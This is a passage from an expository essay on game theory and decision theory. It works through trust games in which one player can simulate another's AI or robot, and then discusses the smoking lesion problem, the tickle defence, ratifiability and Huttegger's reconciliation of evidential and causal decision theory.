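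Alice does equally well by simulating and by trusting blindly when Bobble's AI betrays her 7% of the time. Bobble gets $25,000 if its AI cooperates. If its AI betrays her, Bobble gets $150,000 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, so it is indifferent between cooperating and betraying if she trusts blindly one time in six. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Alice pays for the simulation, but Bobble also earns more than it would if she couldn't predict its AI.

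If the simulation cost only $1,000, Bobble would betray Alice 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750. She would still simulate five times in six, because that frequency depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually betrays and Alice walks out without simulating. Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide class of games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated. In these games, if a technical condition about ties holds, cheap enough simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

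In other games, a player gains from being predictable at the other's expense. In the game below, the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | The other player picks left | The other player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator picks up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| The simulator picks down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player picks left, because left gives it a higher payoff whatever the simulator does. The simulator therefore picks down and gets 2, while the other player gets 1. If the simulator can first see what the other player will pick, the other player can pick right, knowing that the simulator's best reply is up. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. Ann hoped to gain in the same way by letting Ben see that she had committed to $9.

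Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could each earn 100 from a joint business, and one of them would keep his share in a password-protected account. If his partner could simulate him, she could learn the password and steal the money. He would foresee this and refuse to go into business with her, so neither would earn anything.

### When simulation reveals only the odds

In these examples, the simulator learns exactly what the other player will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a player with a private source of randomness. Alice can then learn the probability of each action but not which one will occur. This time Bob sends a robot to deal with her, and simulating it reduces her payoff by 2. If she trusts the robot, she and Bob each get 20 if it cooperates, but she loses 100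 and Bob gains 100 if it betrays her.

A robot that always cooperated would earn her trust, but so would one that cooperated 99% of the time, and Bob would earn more from it. He can keep lowering the cooperation rate p as long as trusting the robot doesn't lose her money on average:

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 0

The lowest rate that satisfies this is 83.3%. Alice needs a rate of 85% to recover the cost of the simulation, but once she has paid it, it no longer affects her choice. At 83.3%, she expects to gain nothing from trusting the robot, so simulating would leave her 2 worse off overall. She therefore walks out without simulating, and Bob's private randomness leaves both of them with nothing.

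Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that learning the odds can't create an equilibrium that is better for both if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing. (They assume that this player never picks a response when another would be better for both.) But the simulation can help if Alice has another option. Suppose that she can trust the robot partially, without its knowing. Each of them then gets 10 if it cooperates, and she loses 25 while Bob gains 25 if it betrays her. Full trust is at least as good for her as partial trust when

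20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p)

This requires p to be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. Bob now has a reason not to go below that, because he earns much more when she trusts the robot fully. At this rate, she gains about 5.9 on average before paying for the simulation.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time, but in 8% of cases he sends one that always betrays. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes trusts it partially without simulating it. With these numbers, she gains about 3.4 on average and Bob about 17.2. Her option of partial trust serves the same purpose as a credible promise from Bob, because it makes sending a less reliable robot unprofitable for him.

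Private randomness can also make cooperation possible. The man who wouldn't go into business with his partner could choose his password at random. If she could simulate him but learn only the odds of each choice he might make, she would know whether he was likely to cooperate but not what his password was. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct a game in which both players gain if the simulator can learn the odds, but not if she can learn the exact actions.

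### Knowing one's own beliefs and desires

The hitchhiker and Bobble gain from what others can predict about them. An agent can also gain from knowing itself, even if nobody is trying to predict it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of a fatal cancer, compared with 1% for people without the lesion. Smoking doesn't cause cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

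Suppose she would be 90% sure she had the lesion if she smoked, and 10% sure if she abstained. Her estimated chance of cancer would then be about 89% if she smoked and 11% if she abstained. An EDT agent therefore abstains, although her choice only helps her predict whether she will get cancer and has no effect on it.

On the tickle defence, she avoids this mistake if she has already noticed her craving, and she smokes and gains the $1,000. Eells argued that a rational agent doesn't even need a particular sensation like a craving. A hidden cause can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows those, her choice tells her nothing more about the cause. If T is what she knows about her beliefs and desires, then

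P(lesion | she smokes, T) = P(lesion | T)

Richard Jeffrey's test of ratifiability has the same effect. An option passes if it still looks best once the agent has decided on it. Suppose she has decided to abstain. She has already learned what she can about the lesion from her decision, so actually abstaining would give her no further evidence, while smoking would be worth $1,000. Abstaining therefore fails the test. Smoking passes, because if she has decided to smoke, abstaining would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

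The same reasoning makes an EDT agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Once she knows the beliefs and desires on which the predictor based its forecast, taking one box is no longer evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theorists would count this as an improvement, but if the predictor foresees that she will take both boxes, her self-knowledge costs her nearly a million dollars.

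Eells and Jeffrey assumed that an agent would have the necessary self-knowledge by the end of her deliberation. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) examines whether she would. Suppose that an EDT agent initially thinks box B is 90% likely to be full if she takes one box and 10% likely if she takes both. Taking one box then looks better by $799,000, so she becomes more confident that she will do it. As she learns about her own beliefs and desires, the gap between 90% and 10% shrinks. The options look equally good when the gap reaches 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1% of a million dollars is $1,000.

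In a model by Brian Skyrms, the gap closes completely only as she becomes certain of her choice. She moves towards one box until the gap reaches 0.1 points, then stops, almost certain that she will take one box. She settles on both boxes only if she was nearly certain of taking both at the start. In this model, self-knowledge doesn't reliably lead EDT to the same choice as CDT.

Huttegger objects that she has no reason to stop there. Her choice is still evidence about the million, so she may learn more by thinking further about why she would make that choice. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking even when the options look equally good. Once it falls below 0.1 points, taking both boxes looks better, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both. In one version of the model, she also becomes certain that box B is empty.

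Huttegger's conclusion depends on how completely the agent can know herself. With these payoffs, self-knowledge has to remove all but 1/800 of the original gap. He accepts that this may not happen if she thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. Her choice would then still be evidence of something she couldn't discover by examining her beliefs and desires. He says such an agent lacks integrity, because she thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice.

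The philosopher David Lewis objected that a decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know their own beliefs and desires. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is also demanding, since the agent has to identify and weigh all the relevant causes. He thinks it is fair to compare the best versions of the theories, even if real people can't always follow them.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defence and Jeffrey's test can get an EDT agent to smoke, but say that neither helps in some other problems where EDT fails for similar reasons, such as the termite letter.

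An FDT agent smokes without needing to examine her desires, because the lesion doesn't depend on what her decision procedure returns. She still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction does depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a CDT agent, who would bind herself before the prediction to take one box, would refuse to bind herself to give up smoking.
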